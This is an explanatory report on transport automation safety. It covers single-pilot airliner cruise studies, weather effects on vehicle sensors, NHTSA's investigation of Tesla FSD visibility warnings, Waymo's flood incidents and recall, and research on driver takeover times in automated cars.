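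Sensors can measure heartbeat, eye movements or brain activity, but no single instrument detects every kind of incapacitation. A very sensitive alarm will go off when nothing is wrong, but with a less sensitive one, a pilot may have been asleep or dead for several minutes before it sounds. Some Boeing aircraft display a message when the crew has not touched certain controls for a set time, but a healthy pilot in cruise may have no reason to touch anything. Researchers tested a similar Airbus system on 28 flights and found that control inputs alone were not enough to identify a tired pilot.

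A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot is equally likely to fall ill at any moment between visits, the average delay before the next visit would be seven and a half minutes, five times the 90-second standard. An attendant on a brief visit might also not notice confusion in a pilot who was still talking, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

In level cruise, a working autopilot can usually keep the aircraft safe while the resting pilot wakes and reaches the cockpit. Incapacitation is far more dangerous without a second pilot aboard. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data from 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32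 deaths, and all the deaths occurred in single-pilot operations. These figures strongly support having a second pilot aboard, but they don't show how well a pilot woken from rest would take over. They also predate systems that can land a small aircraft automatically when its pilot collapses.

A second pilot offers little protection against a colleague who means harm. In 2015, the first officer of a Germanwings airliner deliberately crashed it after the captain left the cockpit. Leaving one pilot alone for longer periods would create more opportunities for such acts.

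### Weather and failures met alone

Before one pilot left to rest, the crew would discuss the weather ahead and the airports they could divert to. The lone pilot could then steer around a storm that both had expected. If an unexpected storm called for a difficult decision, the lone pilot would have to recognise this and wake the other in time. An airliner cruising at 900 kilometres an hour reaches a storm 150 kilometres ahead in ten minutes, but sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can last 35 minutes, so the woken pilot might still be impaired when the aircraft reached the storm.

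In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) examined how pilots make such decisions. In September 2024, nine two-pilot crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. This time the captain rested and the other pilot flew alone. The captains waited in a briefing room or coffee bar instead of sleeping. To imitate sleep inertia, the procedure barred them from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes after their wake-up call.

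The first scenario was a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, passing Lisbon. Ten minutes after the captain had left, the cabin crew reported a dizzy passenger. In later calls, they reported that the passenger had lost consciousness, recovered, and finally had a heart attack, and that a doctor on board wanted an immediate landing. Meanwhile, the weather in Lisbon, the obvious place to divert to, worsened until the airport closed. Four of the nine pilots called the captain back after the first or second report because they expected the work to increase. The other five waited until the passenger had a heart attack. Some very experienced pilots said their priority was to reach the destination, and they would not break off a flight at the first sign of a medical problem.

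One of the five who waited set course for Lisbon, overlooking the closure. He noticed the mistake only after the captain had returned and the two had worked through the decision using a standard list of facts, options and risks. They diverted to Faro instead, which added a few minutes' flying. If they had discovered the closure during the approach, they would have had much less time to replan.

A second opinion helped in this case, but that does not show that lone pilots make more mistakes. In another crew, the captain came back early, missed the notice about the airport, and first chose Lisbon himself. That crew eventually settled on Rabat. In eight of the 18 runs across both scenarios, the pilot flying picked a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty, and in four of those eight the crew later changed the choice. Some of those changes were based on preference, such as for a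 longer runway or better weather.

In the second scenario, a flight from Munich to San Francisco was over the North Atlantic when one of the aircraft's hydraulic systems overheated. All nine pilots called the captain back, as their checklist required. As soon as the captain sat down, the second hydraulic system began to fail too, and the pilot flying had to deal with it alone while the captain waited out the 15 minutes. The median rating for mental demand in this phase was 7.9 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 3.0 for the same phase of the medical scenario. Two pilots rated it 10 and two rated it 0. The median fell only to 6.8 once both pilots were working, so most of the mental demand came from the failure rather than from being alone.

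The 15-minute rule worked badly. In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain began entering data or helping with decisions before the 15 minutes were up, even though both pilots had just been briefed on the rule. One crew that did wait kept flying towards Iceland, away from the British airports, although the aircraft's displays showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. A captain is legally responsible for the flight, and several captains said they would always want a part in choosing where to divert. Zon and Roelen expected pilots to break such a rule in a real emergency. Breaking it would be dangerous because people who have just woken tend to overestimate how alert they are.

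More encouragingly, the captains rated their awareness of the situation at least as highly as the pilots who had been flying throughout rated theirs, and most said the aircraft's status pages had made it easy to catch up. But none of the captains had been asleep, and the aircraft had diagnosed both hydraulic faults correctly. Several crews thought an ambiguous fault, such as unreliable airspeed readings, would be much harder to handle.

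### What the conclusion means

Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody could yet show that flying with one pilot asleep is as safe as flying with two on duty, though they did not conclude that it is unsafe. Under an equivalence requirement, the people proposing a change have to supply that proof. The study identified disadvantages of having a lone pilot, including slower detection of illness and no cross-checking. There might also be benefits, such as pilots being fresher for the landing after sleeping, but the study could not establish whether they would be. In the A320 experiment, only one of the two first officers who completed the full rest was noticeably less tired than his captain afterwards.

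The manufacturers told the researchers that their aircraft would monitor the pilot and help the crew through handovers, but gave no details. The experiments therefore tested existing cockpits with one pilot taken away and paper checklists added. Better equipment might solve some of the problems the crews had, but nobody outside the companies could judge how many. Fourteen crews in two simulators are also too few to reveal rare errors, and a simulated engine fire is less frightening than a real one.

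### The manufacturers' case and the pilots' case

Manufacturers argue that modern airliners are already so automated that one pilot can manage long stretches of cruise, provided that new systems, procedures and training make up for the missing second pilot. Roelen and colleagues note that Airbus already offers automatic emergency descents and an autopilot that follows collision-avoidance instructions, and that the company claims to have autopilots that keep working through system failures. These features would cover several of the emergencies in which a lone pilot has only seconds to act, but they help less with decisions like the choice between Lisbon and Faro.

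The plan is commercially attractive because airlines could fly long routes with fewer pilots, but this depends on regulators also letting crews work longer hours. Zon and Roelen found no sign that regulators would allow this and expected little economic benefit without it, while airlines would still have to pay for new equipment and training.

Regulators have already certified several light business jets, including the Cessna Citation 525 and the Pilatus PC-24, for a single pilot, provided certain equipment is installed. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck explain that regulators accept this partly because fewer people would die in a crash. Airliners can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers, so this precedent does not establish how much risk would be acceptable on an airliner.

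Pilots' unions oppose smaller crews, and the Air Line Pilots Association bases much of its case on the accidents that crews prevent. Pilots in the A320 experiment added the longer-term objection that junior pilots learn a great deal from flying beside experienced ones, and would learn less if one of the two pilots were usually asleep. Unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, but these interests don't make the arguments wrong.

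*Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists both manufacturers and pilots' associations in the study's consultation group, including Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations. The subject was so sensitive that in September 2023 EASA asked the researchers to stop updating and promoting their website.

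## How automation recognises its limits and what it does then

If weather interferes with an automated vehicle's sensors, the software has to detect that it is missing part of the scene and then do something that makes the vehicle safer. It can fail at either step. In several Tesla crashes, the software detected poor visibility too late or not at all. A Waymo robotaxi in Texas detected floodwater and slowed down, but still drove into it.

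### What weather does to sensors

Automated road vehicles rely on up to three main kinds of sensor. Cameras record the light that reaches them. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distance, and radar does much the same with radio waves.

Fog is made of droplets about a hundredth of a millimetre across, which scatter both visible light and the near-infrared light of a lidar. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which a dark object keeps only 5% of its contrast against the sky. In even fog, the share of the contrast that survives over a distance R is

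e^(−αR)

where α measures how strongly the fog scatters light. In fog with a visibility of 60 metres, as in the earlier example of the stalled lorry, α is about 0.05 per metre. A camera looking at the lorry from 60 metres away therefore has 5% of the normal contrast to work with. Lidar does worse, because its light has to cross the fog twice. The reflection from the lorry is e^(−6), or about 0.25%, as strong as it would be in clear air. At 30 metres it is 5% as strong. A sensitive receiver can still pick up weak reflections, but the droplets close to the car also send back false ones.

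Car radar typically uses a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so fog barely weakens it. But radar shows little detail. If it can only separate objects at least one degree apart, it cannot distinguish two objects 2 metres apart at a distance of 120 metres. It might detect a lorry well before a camera could, without showing whether the lorry is in the car's lane or on the shoulder. Software that braked hard for every such echo would often brake when the lane was clear.

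Other conditions affect the sensors differently.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | Bright light washes out part of the image | Little effect, unless the sun shines straight into the receiver | No effect |
| Heavy rain | Drops on the lens and spray from other vehicles blur the image | Weaker reflections, and false ones from spray | Some loss of range |
| Snow | Hides lane lines and can cover the lens | False reflections from flakes; snow can cover the window | Wet snow on the cover can block the signal |
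| Standing water | Reflections can hide the water's edge and the road beneath | The surface reflects pulses away from the car, leaving a gap | Little information about depth |

The size of these effects depends on the equipment and the severity of the weather. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla how far away its sensors could detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA excluded conditions that a car can overcome itself, such as ordinary rain (with wipers) and darkness (with headlights).

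None of these sensors can easily measure from a distance how deep muddy water is or how slippery the road is, which are two of the most important quantities in bad weather. A car can work out the grip from how its wheels slip, but only once it is already on the ice. Developers therefore need to test a vehicle's reactions as well as its sensors. Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025) describes closed tracks on which its cars lose traction on ice, followed by simulations of rare events such as a once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo was still testing in snow and winter conditions more than a year later, although it had opened a service in Denver that September.

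### How software estimates what it is missing

A complete camera failure is easy to detect because the images stop. Washed-out images are a harder problem to detect because the software still produces a list of objects from them. If that list contains no vehicle ahead, it doesn't show whether the road is empty or the software has missed a lorry.

Engineers have several ways to tell these cases apart. Software can check the image, since fog removes fine detail from distant objects first, and dirt on a lens stays in the same place while the scene moves. It can compare sensors. If the radar picks up a strong echo where the camera image shows nothing, that is a sign that one of them is wrong. It can also look for mapped objects. If a map shows a road sign 100 metres ahead and the camera does not detect it until it is 40 metres away, the camera's useful range is probably nearer 40 metres. The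 car can then use the stopping-distance equation to find a speed from which it could stop within that range.

Another method is to train a classifier on images that people have labelled as foggy, glaring or clear. The classifier scores each new image, and the system issues a warning when the score passes a threshold. Tesla's cars seem to use something similar, judging by NHTSA's questions to the company. NHTSA asked about two versions, called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", requesting the size of the training data, the thresholds, and how often each version was right and wrong.

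Lowering a detector's warning threshold catches more dangerous conditions but produces more false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in 100 out of every 100,000 minutes of driving. A sensitive detector that catches 95% of the dangerous minutes and wrongly reacts to 1% of the safe ones gives 95 useful warnings and 999 false ones. A stricter detector that catches 70% and wrongly reacts to 0.1% gives 70 useful warnings and about 100 false ones. Drivers would find the stricter detector much less annoying and more believable, but it would miss 30 dangerous minutes instead of 5.

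The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that the system cannot see well enough, acting is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of acting needlessly and M is the additional harm from failing to act when action was needed. If a miss is 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm, the system should act once the probability passes about 0.1%. The threshold should also depend on the action. Easing off the accelerator costs little if the fog turns out to be thin, so a car can do it on weak evidence. Stopping dead on a motorway could cause a crash, and needs much stronger evidence.

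A warning also has to arrive early enough for the driver to respond, and delays add up. NHTSA asked Tesla how long its system takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, how long it then takes to determine whether to stay engaged, when it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. The driver's own takeover time is added to these delays. If the software takes two seconds to confirm that visibility is poor and the driver takes three to respond, a car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 153 metres before braking begins, which is far too late if visibility is 60 metres. To be useful at that speed, the system would have to recognise the fog bank before entering it, or slow the car on its own while still assessing the conditions.

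### Tesla's late warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it at all times. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar from its driving system in mid-2021, and introduced software to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras.

NHTSA opened an investigation into this software in October 2024, after four reported crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation then covered an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, which had killed one person and injured another. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA reported that the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed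 further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

A driver most needs a warning about these two failures, and here they occurred together. The same cameras had to detect the vehicle ahead and provide the evidence that their own view was impaired. A radar could have supplied independent evidence in dust or glare, though software would still have had to decide which sensor to rely on. NHTSA has asked for all the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The regulator's letter does not describe what the document contains.

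Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. It might not have prevented them, because an earlier alert might only have reduced the speed of the impact, or the driver might not have responded. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

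Tesla has also described a more fundamental fix. According to NHTSA, the company said on an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" method eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. Working from raw sensor readings could plausibly recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not recover light that dust or fog had scattered before it reached the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the test results and its assessment of whether the method would have helped in each crash.

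Under supervised automation, the driver is supposed to watch the road and can see fog without being told, but does not see through the car's cameras. Someone who has lowered the sun visor may have a good view of the road while low sun washes out the camera image, and would have no reason to suspect that the software had lost track of the car in front. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene.

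Even a Level 5 car might have to pull over in a white-out. Tesla's publicity may have made this harder to understand. NHTSA listed 15 public statements and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Tesla said that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and in another its chief executive, Elon Musk, said FSD could operate in all conditions.

The regulator also asked why Tesla had changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A less prominent alert bothers drivers less when it is false, but they are also more likely to miss a real one, especially if they are looking elsewhere. The regulator asked whether changes meant to reduce needless braking had caused the system to miss more real hazards. Tesla's answers would show how it had weighed false alarms against missed hazards.

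Nine crashes cannot show how often the warnings fail, because NHTSA's sample, like other accident records, leaves out the cases where they worked. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA thinks some may have gone unreported. In March 2026, NHTSA was looking at six more incidents.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer the July letter, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those about individual crashes, the radar document and needless braking (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

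### Waymo and the San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, water on a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, swept a driverless Waymo robotaxi into a creek. The car was carrying no passengers, and the road had a speed limit of 40 miles an hour (64 kilometres an hour). In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing published by NHTSA, Waymo said that the car had "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

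The car's perception had worked well enough to detect that the road might be impassable, but its response was wrong. Slowing down helps in fog, and in a puddle it reduces splashing and the loss of grip on a thin film of water, but it doesn't make deep water safe to enter. A car that may be facing a flood has to stay out until the depth is known.

Judging the depth of floodwater is difficult for people too. A local driver may remember that an underpass floods, or watch how far the water comes up the wheels of the car in front. In principle, software with a detailed map could do better. If it can locate the water's edge, and the map shows that the road dips half a metre below that point, it can estimate that the water is about half a metre deep at the bottom. This works only if the water's surface is level and the flood has not washed away the road.

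Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the accident and decided four days later to recall all 3,791 vehicles with the driverless system. As an immediate remedy, it changed the cars' maps and added weather-related limits to keep them off faster roads where and when flooding was more likely. These changes narrowed the operational design domain but did not make the cars better at judging water. A permanent remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

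Such a limit depends on knowing when a flood is likely. On 20 May, a month after the new restrictions took effect, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded Atlanta road during a sudden storm and was stuck there for about an hour. According to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's other triggers for restricting service had taken effect. The car had to rely on its own detection of the water, which did not keep it off the flooded road.

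In the same storm, one passenger, Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), spent two and a half hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes because her car got stuck three times. The Washington Times (2026) reported that she told a television station the car had got past one pool of water but did not seem to slow down enough for the next.

Waymo suspended its Atlanta service and two days later announced a pause in Texas because of forecasts of severe weather. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) put the total at six. Other reports named five: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Service in San Antonio had been suspended since late April, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026).

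The cars also made the opposite error. In early May, one stalled in Austin because of water on the road while human drivers in the next lane went through without difficulty, according to witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today. Their success doesn't prove that driving through was wise, because drivers who enter a flooded road often get away with it, as do airline crews who continue an unstable approach. Still, a car that stops at every large puddle becomes an obstacle in wet weather, while one that is too willing to continue may end up in a creek. Tesla faces the same trade-off with its warnings, but Waymo's cars have no driver to catch a missed hazard or overrule a false alarm.

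### Forecasts as a limit

In November 2026, storms in the San Francisco Bay Area allowed a rough comparison between restricting the service and stopping it. On Wednesday 18 November, Waymo had been following a storm for hours and had reduced the number of cars on the road. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that the city received 58.7 millimetres of rain, the most on that date since 1918, and that at least five of the remaining cars still got stuck in flooded streets, according to the mayor. It also describes a passenger who waited half an hour at a flooded junction until company staff moved the car remotely. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m., after the trouble had begun.

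The following Sunday, with more storms and unusually high tides on the way, Waymo announced that it would stop all Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday. It wrote that operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads. The company had been talking to the mayor's office for several days.

That knowledge came from the company, its forecasts and the city. The cars had not reliably supplied it in San Antonio, Atlanta or San Francisco. People looking at a forecast can act hours before the first street floods, while every car can still get back to a depot. A car's sensors can detect water only once it is there, and perhaps only within a few dozen metres.

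Forecasts are an imprecise guide to when and where to pause service, though. A regional pause also removes cars from streets that never flood, and a cloudburst like the one in Atlanta can arrive before any alert. Waymo's pause on 23 November does not prove that its cars would have failed, because the company had other reasons to stop. City officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, and Waymo said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews. The flood incidents do not give a failure rate either, because calculating one would require knowing how many flooded streets the cars recognised and avoided.

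A company can impose this kind of limit more easily when it owns the cars. Waymo owns every car it recalled, and it changed the limits for the whole fleet on the day of the San Antonio accident. Tesla's cars belong to their drivers, who each decide whether to set out in fog and whether to switch on FSD.

### Slow down, reroute, stop or stay home

Slowing down is usually the first response to try, because it disrupts the trip very little and gives the sensors more time to detect hazards. It helps with fog, spray and ice, as long as the traffic behind slows down too. Rerouting works if the system detects the hazard before the car reaches it and can find a safer road. A car that detects a flooded underpass can mark it on the map for all the others. In a large storm, however, many roads may flood at once, so the detour may be no safer.

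Automated driving standards treat stopping as the normal way to reach a minimal risk condition, but how safe it is depends on where the car stops. In the fog described earlier, with a visibility of 60 metres, an automated car that stops in its lane on a wet road becomes the same kind of hazard as the stalled lorry. Suppose a driver comes up behind at 90 kilometres an hour, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes as hard as the road allows, with a friction coefficient of 0.4. The driver still hits the stopped car at about 76 kilometres an hour. If the car ahead had kept moving at 50 kilometres an hour, the same driver could have slowed to match its speed with about 28 metres to spare.

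A car that has to stop because its sensors cannot detect the road clearly would do better to drive slowly to an exit or a wide shoulder, but the same poor sensing makes it difficult to get there. Designers can get around this by making the car pull off the road while its sensors are only partly degraded, or by having it store the layout of the last stretch they detected clearly.

A stopped car can cause trouble even at the lower speeds of a city street. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) reports that during the San Francisco storm, one Waymo car stopped in a flooded pedestrian crossing, so that other cars had to drive around it, and another sat in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside. That advice is sensible beside moving traffic, but it could be fatal in rising water.

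A car that stops in floodwater can start to float as the water rises. As a rough calculation, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 8 square metres, so every 10 centimetres of water above its underside pushes it up with a force equal to the weight of about 800 kilograms. If the car weighs two tonnes and no water has leaked in, it floats when the water is about 25 centimetres above its underside, or 40 centimetres deep if the car has 15 centimetres of ground clearance. A current can push it sideways earlier, because the tyres lose grip as the water takes their load. A car that stops in 20 centimetres of water may therefore be safe at first but adrift once the water rises another 20 centimetres. The car should stop before the water's edge, with room to back away. If it is already in the water, it may be safer to keep moving towards higher ground.

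Suspending the service avoids these choices only for cars that have not set out. Those already on the road have to finish their trips or find somewhere to wait. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). A suspension also leaves would-be passengers to travel some other way, and if they drive themselves through the storm that prompted it, some of the risk moves to their cars.

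An aeroplane in flight has fewer options. It can slow down only to a point, because at half the speed, a wing at the same angle to the airflow produces a quarter of the lift. Raising the nose makes up for some of the loss until the airflow separates from the wing and the aircraft stalls. The aircraft can also reroute around a storm, divert to another airport, or circle until the weather clears, though it can circle only until its fuel runs low. The equivalent of Waymo's pause is staying on the ground, which is possible only before take-off.

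An aircraft cannot pull over and stop when its autopilot loses reliable sensor data. If ice blocks the airspeed probes and their readings disagree, the autopilot may disconnect, and the crew must immediately fly the aircraft themselves.

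## Handing control back to a human

A Level 3 car is supposed to give its driver more notice than an airline crew gets when the autopilot disconnects. But the driver may be reading or watching a film when the takeover request comes, so safety depends on what they can do in the next few seconds.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving along a motorway into thickening fog while its driver reads.

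1. The system reaches a limit. Its cameras no longer pick up the lane lines far enough ahead, and fog this thick is outside its operational design domain.
2. It issues a takeover request, such as a chime and a red message, and continues to drive, perhaps more slowly.
3. The driver stops reading, looks up, and moves their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals.
4. The driver works out how far they can see, what the traffic is doing and what the automation cannot handle.
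5. The driver makes a first deliberate input. Researchers usually count a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees, or a press on the brake pedal of more than 10% of its travel.
6. The driver's steering and speed become steady.

Takeover time ends at step 5. Some researchers measure only to step 3, when the driver's hands reach the wheel, but *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, excluded studies that did so. Getting into position takes about the same time in most situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex, so that time is a poor measure of how hard a takeover is.

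*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (Peng, Chen and Chen, 2022) describes a simulator experiment at Tongji University in Shanghai in which drivers pressed a button to take control and then drove. They pressed it after 3.1 seconds on average, whether the car in front was holding its speed or braking hard. After pressing it, they took an average of 5.3 seconds to first use the pedals or wheel when the car in front held its speed, and 2.7 seconds when it braked hard.

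### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues (2019), cited by Liang and colleagues, analysed 520 takeover cases from the literature. The mean takeover times in these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Within studies, most drivers respond fairly quickly but a few take much longer. A designer who plans for the average driver will therefore leave many people too little time.

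Some of the variation comes from traffic. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than half a second. Age made little difference in that experiment, but in another, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61.

Urgency also affects how quickly drivers resume control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study in which drivers who faced no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. The slowest may have been able to respond faster, since nothing was forcing them to hurry.

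### Why real cars give different figures

Most of these figures come from driving simulators. Using reports from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers in real cars, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the literature. Manufacturers' reports of this kind come from test drivers, whose job is to watch the road and be ready to intervene, so the shorter time doesn't show that ordinary drivers will do better on the road than in a simulator. A test driver has mostly completed steps 3 and 4 before the request, while someone reading a book still has to do them.

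Simulators also distort how drivers behave. People who come to a laboratory for a takeover experiment expect a takeover, and may have been "driving" for only a few minutes. *Your Interface, Your Control*, a 2025 simulator study, warns that its reaction times may be shorter than those on real roads, where drivers go for long periods without intervening. People may also be less careful in a simulator because a crash hurts nobody. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) found shorter takeover times in high-fidelity simulators than in simpler ones.

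A third kind of evidence comes from ordinary drivers on real roads, but it mostly covers Level 2 systems, which drivers have to supervise. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and studied 6,206 that happened during ordinary lane keeping or car following. In 65.6% of the takeovers where drivers braked or steered, they began doing so before the system disengaged. Many of these drivers were responding to the road rather than to a request, so there was no request from which to measure a takeover time. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a Level 3 driver watching a film would respond to one.

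### Too little time and too much

The time budget has to cover more than the takeover time, because a driver's first input does not immediately make the car safe. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. For each, they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Among drivers who braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. The danger can therefore still be growing after a driver has taken over. This doesn't show that the drivers braked worse than the automation would have, since the gap keeps closing until the car brakes hard enough.

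Liang and colleagues therefore propose a simple rule:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to steady the car and avoid the hazard, and allows for errors in the prediction. Across studies that recommended a time budget, the buffer averaged 6.0 seconds, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. In one experiment that compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit.

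The review describes the effect of the time budget as an inverted U. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. Outcomes improve as the budget grows, then level off and slowly get worse. A driver asked to take over long before anything seems wrong may ignore the request as a false alarm. Unnecessarily early handovers are also inefficient and annoying.

The evidence is much better for the first half of the curve than for the second. The review's table of examples lists 11 studies whose recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Eight recommended the longest budget they tested or a longer one, so they could not have found the point at which extra time stops helping. One study that tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds found 10 seconds acceptable, but in another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The review proposes the curve as a relationship for researchers to test and does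 not quantify it.

Another difficulty with the rule is that drivers take longer to respond when they are given more time. In one of the 11 studies, the mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget and 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget. A car therefore cannot simply predict how long its driver needs and add a buffer, because the budget itself affects how long the driver takes. A quick response under pressure may also be a poor one, so a short takeover time does not prove that the budget was long enough.

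### Takeovers in fog, rain and snow

Two simulator experiments on takeovers in fog had apparently opposite results. Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of older driver's take-over control performance in highly automated vehicles*, tested 37 drivers aged 20 to 35 and 39 aged 60 to 81. According to Newcastle University (2019), where they did the work, the drivers were totally disengaged, reading aloud from an iPad while turned away from the wheel with their feet out of the footwell. After a minute of automated driving, the car detected a stationary car in its lane and gave them 20 seconds to take over and change lanes. Half the test scenarios were on a city road at 30 miles an hour and half on a motorway at 60 (97 kilometres an hour).

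Each participant drove in clear weather (visibility of about 1,000 metres), rain (400 metres), snow (200 metres) and fog (100 metres). Bad weather, especially snow and fog, made takeovers slower and worse. On average, drivers changed lanes more sharply and passed much closer to the stationary car in snow and fog than in clear weather or rain.

In Peng and colleagues' experiment, 30 drivers watched videos while their car followed another at 80 kilometres an hour, either in clear weather or in fog with a visibility of 140 metres. The gap between the cars was two, three or four seconds. At the takeover request, the car in front held its speed, braked moderately or braked hard. The experiment covered all 18 combinations of weather, gap and lead-car behaviour in 540 runs. Fog had no significant effect on how fast the drivers responded, what they did first or how close they came to a collision.

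| | Li and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Stationary car | Car in front, which may brake |
| Distance to it at the request | 268 m (city) or 536 m (motorway) | 44 to 89 m |
| Visibility in fog | 100 m | 140 m |
| Speed of response in fog | Slower | No significant change |
| Quality of control in fog | Worse | No significant change in collision risk |

The distance to the car ahead probably explains most of the disagreement. In the Shanghai experiment, that car was never more than about 89 metres away, so drivers could still see it and its brake lights through the fog. Peng and colleagues give the same explanation and call for tests in thicker fog. In the Newcastle experiment, the stationary car was hidden at first. The request to take over came 20 seconds ahead, but a driver who kept to the original speed on the foggy motorway would see the car only 3.7 seconds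 before reaching it, so most of the 20 seconds passed before the driver could tell what the problem was.

Responding quickly did not guarantee safety in fog or in clear weather. In Shanghai, the car in front braked in 360 runs. Twelve of these ended in a collision, and in more than half, the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds, the researchers' threshold for high risk. Drivers who braked first had much lower odds of falling below that threshold than those who first steered or accelerated. When the car in front braked moderately at the two longer gaps, more drivers accelerated first in fog than in clear weather. They may have misjudged the distance, but the difference could also be due to chance.

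Neither experiment is a good guide to a real snowstorm. Li and colleagues' simulator could not make the road slippery, and the automation drove at the same speed in all weathers, though a real system should slow down. The automation also detected the stationary car from 536 metres away in fog with 100 metres' visibility, which would be beyond most real sensors. The participants repeated the scenario four times, so by the later runs they could probably guess what was coming.

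### How a few seconds work out

The effect of a time budget depends on how many drivers are slow, which the average doesn't reveal. As an illustration, assume that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of slow responses. Give it a median of 2.4 seconds and a σ of 0.5, where σ measures the spread of the logarithms of the times. The mean is then

2.4 × e^(0.5²/2) = 2.72 seconds

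which matches the average in the literature. The share of drivers who have still made no input after t seconds is

1 − Φ(ln(t/2.4)/0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table shows how many drivers would have less than a 4-second buffer left when they first acted, or would not have acted at all.

| Time budget | No input before time runs out | Less than 4 seconds left |
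|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 15% | Everyone |
| 7 s | 1.6% | 33% |
| 10 s | 0.2% (about 1 in 460) | 3% |

Four seconds is longer than the average takeover time, but about 15% of drivers would need more. About one in 460 would need more than 10 seconds, so in a fleet that made a million takeover requests a year, drivers would fail to respond within that time about 2,200 times. Very slow responses may be more common than these estimates suggest. Under the assumption behind them, a response as slow as 25.7 seconds would happen about once in a million takeovers, yet the study of drivers who faced no emergency recorded one.

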